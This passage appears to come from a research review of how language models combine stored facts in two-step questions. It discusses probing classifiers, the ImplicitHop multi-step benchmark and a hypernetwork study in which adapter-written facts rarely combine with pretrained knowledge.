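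The models' mistakes give weaker support. Of all the wrong answers, 21.5% were among the classifier's top three guesses for the place in question, compared with 8.8% after Mehri and Schütze shuffled each model's wrong answers. The pretrained model's own top three answers included 11.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So the fine-tuned models seem to rely on the information the classifier reads, but most of their errors have some other cause.

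These experiments are about what Mehri and Schütze call statistical generalization, in which the conclusion is likely but not guaranteed, whereas they class the Tokyo inference as entailment. In their example, Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, so French is probably, but not necessarily, her native language. Similarly, a crab for Paris and a crab for Italy don't logically require a crab for Munich.

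By this standard, dax is closer to statistical generalization than to FIRST-HOP. No training sentence states that people who dax the same city also wug the same animal. The model must infer this pattern from about four people per city and extend it to a fifth, much as Mehri and Schütze's models extend a label from Paris to Munich. This makes it more plausible that readability matters for dax too, though it is still unclear how far their result applies to strict entailment.

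The evidence is also correlational. Mehri and Schütze compared relations that pretraining had already made more or less readable, but didn't make any relation more readable to see whether generalization improved. They didn't study facts that a model learns later, either. Feng and colleagues' models would be well suited to studying such facts, because OLMo-7b learned its facts equally well at two learning rates but drew worse inferences from them at the higher one. Researchers could train a classifier to identify real people's cities from the model's activations, then apply it to the invented people after fine-tuning. If the classifier were less accurate at the higher rate, poor readability would be a likely cause of the worse inferences.

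### Two-step questions in current large models

A much larger training corpus should contain practice for far more second steps, but large models still fail at many two-step questions if they can't write out the steps. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their reasoning mode turned off. The questions chain real Wikidata facts, as in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The chains use 30 relations between popular entities, and the researchers removed any chain with an obvious shortcut, such as a direct Wikidata link between its start and end.

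They scored each model only on chains for which it could recall every individual fact. The three models correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

When the prompt contained the facts, all three models correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions. The test was hard because every entity had an invented name and the prompt also included 16 other chains with the same relations. So the models can follow a short chain without writing out the steps, but have difficulty doing so when the facts are stored in their weights.

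These questions measure how often a model can combine two facts it learned in pretraining, not the effect of fine-tuning. A model that can't combine two familiar facts probably won't do better when one of them is new. The figures may also overstate this ability, since a popular film's title and its director's birth year could appear in the same sentence of the training text, and the model could have memorized the answer.

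Two-step accuracies of 37% to 64% fit the idea that practice is specific to particular facts, because a model with a general procedure for combining what it knows should not fail on a third or more of the simplest cases. But limited depth could also explain the failures. If each additional step succeeded as often as the first combination, the best model would answer about 26% (0.64³) of the four-step questions, and none of the three models reaches half of that. For models whose training text is public, researchers could help separate the explanations by breaking down the two-step results by how often the second fact appears in two-step sentences in that text.

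### Facts that another network writes into the weights

In all of these experiments, the model learned its facts by predicting text. A hypernetwork offers a way to test whether this matters. It is a network that reads a passage and outputs a small weight change, called an adapter, that lets another model answer questions about the passage without further training. If a fact only had to be in the weights to combine with old ones, facts added this way should combine as easily as any others.

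Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning* that new facts hardly combine with old ones. They used the SHINE hypernetwork with Qwen3-8B, and built two-step questions from one real fact that Qwen already knew and one invented fact, which was either in the adapter or in the prompt.

| First step | Second step | Gives the final answer | Stops at the bridge |
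|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Adapter | 3.12% | 95.00% |
| Adapter | Pretraining | 0.25% | 97.00% |
| Pretraining | Prompt | 80.12% | 5.75% |
| Prompt | Pretraining | 83.00% | 0.00% |

For example, the adapter might contain the invented fact that a document called the Climblond Register is entirely about Morocco. When asked for the capital of the country the register is about, the model answered "Morocco". The model had certainly learned the capital of Morocco, and when the first fact was in the prompt, it completed the second step in most cases.

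Zheng and colleagues then added a second chain with the same relations but different entities, and asked about one chain at a time. When the adapter supplied the first step, the model chose the bridge from the right chain about 48% of the time and the one from the wrong chain about 46%. So the adapter had stored which entities go with a relation, but the model could not reliably pick the one that belonged to the document in the question. When the adapter supplied the second step, the model usually found the right bridge from its own knowledge but did not continue to the final answer.

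With the first fact in the adapter and the second in the prompt, the model had answered 96.38% of the questions correctly, but in the control, with two chains present, it answered less than 2% correctly. It had been picking the only answer that matched the relation in the question, without following the chain. FIRST-HOP avoids this problem because a model can't score well on it without using the name.

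The questions in which the adapter supplies the first step have the same structure as FIRST-HOP, where OLMo-7b's rank was perfect. In both cases the second step is an old fact from pretraining, so practice with that step can't explain why FIRST-HOP works and the adapter fails. A plausible reason is that the two methods store the first fact in different forms. Gradient descent changes the weights through the model's existing layers, so it may tend to reuse the form in which those layers already represent cities or countries. A hypernetwork learns its own way of writing facts, and unless its training includes two-step questions, nothing in that training specifically rewards producing a bridge that the later layers can use.

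The comparison is imperfect, however, because Zheng and colleagues count the bridge as a wrong answer, an error that FIRST-HOP's scoring can't detect. They also tested only one hypernetwork, which may have learned to answer any question by repeating something from the passage it was given. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same invented facts, asking the same questions and scoring the answers both ways would show how much of the failure comes from the way the adapter stores facts.
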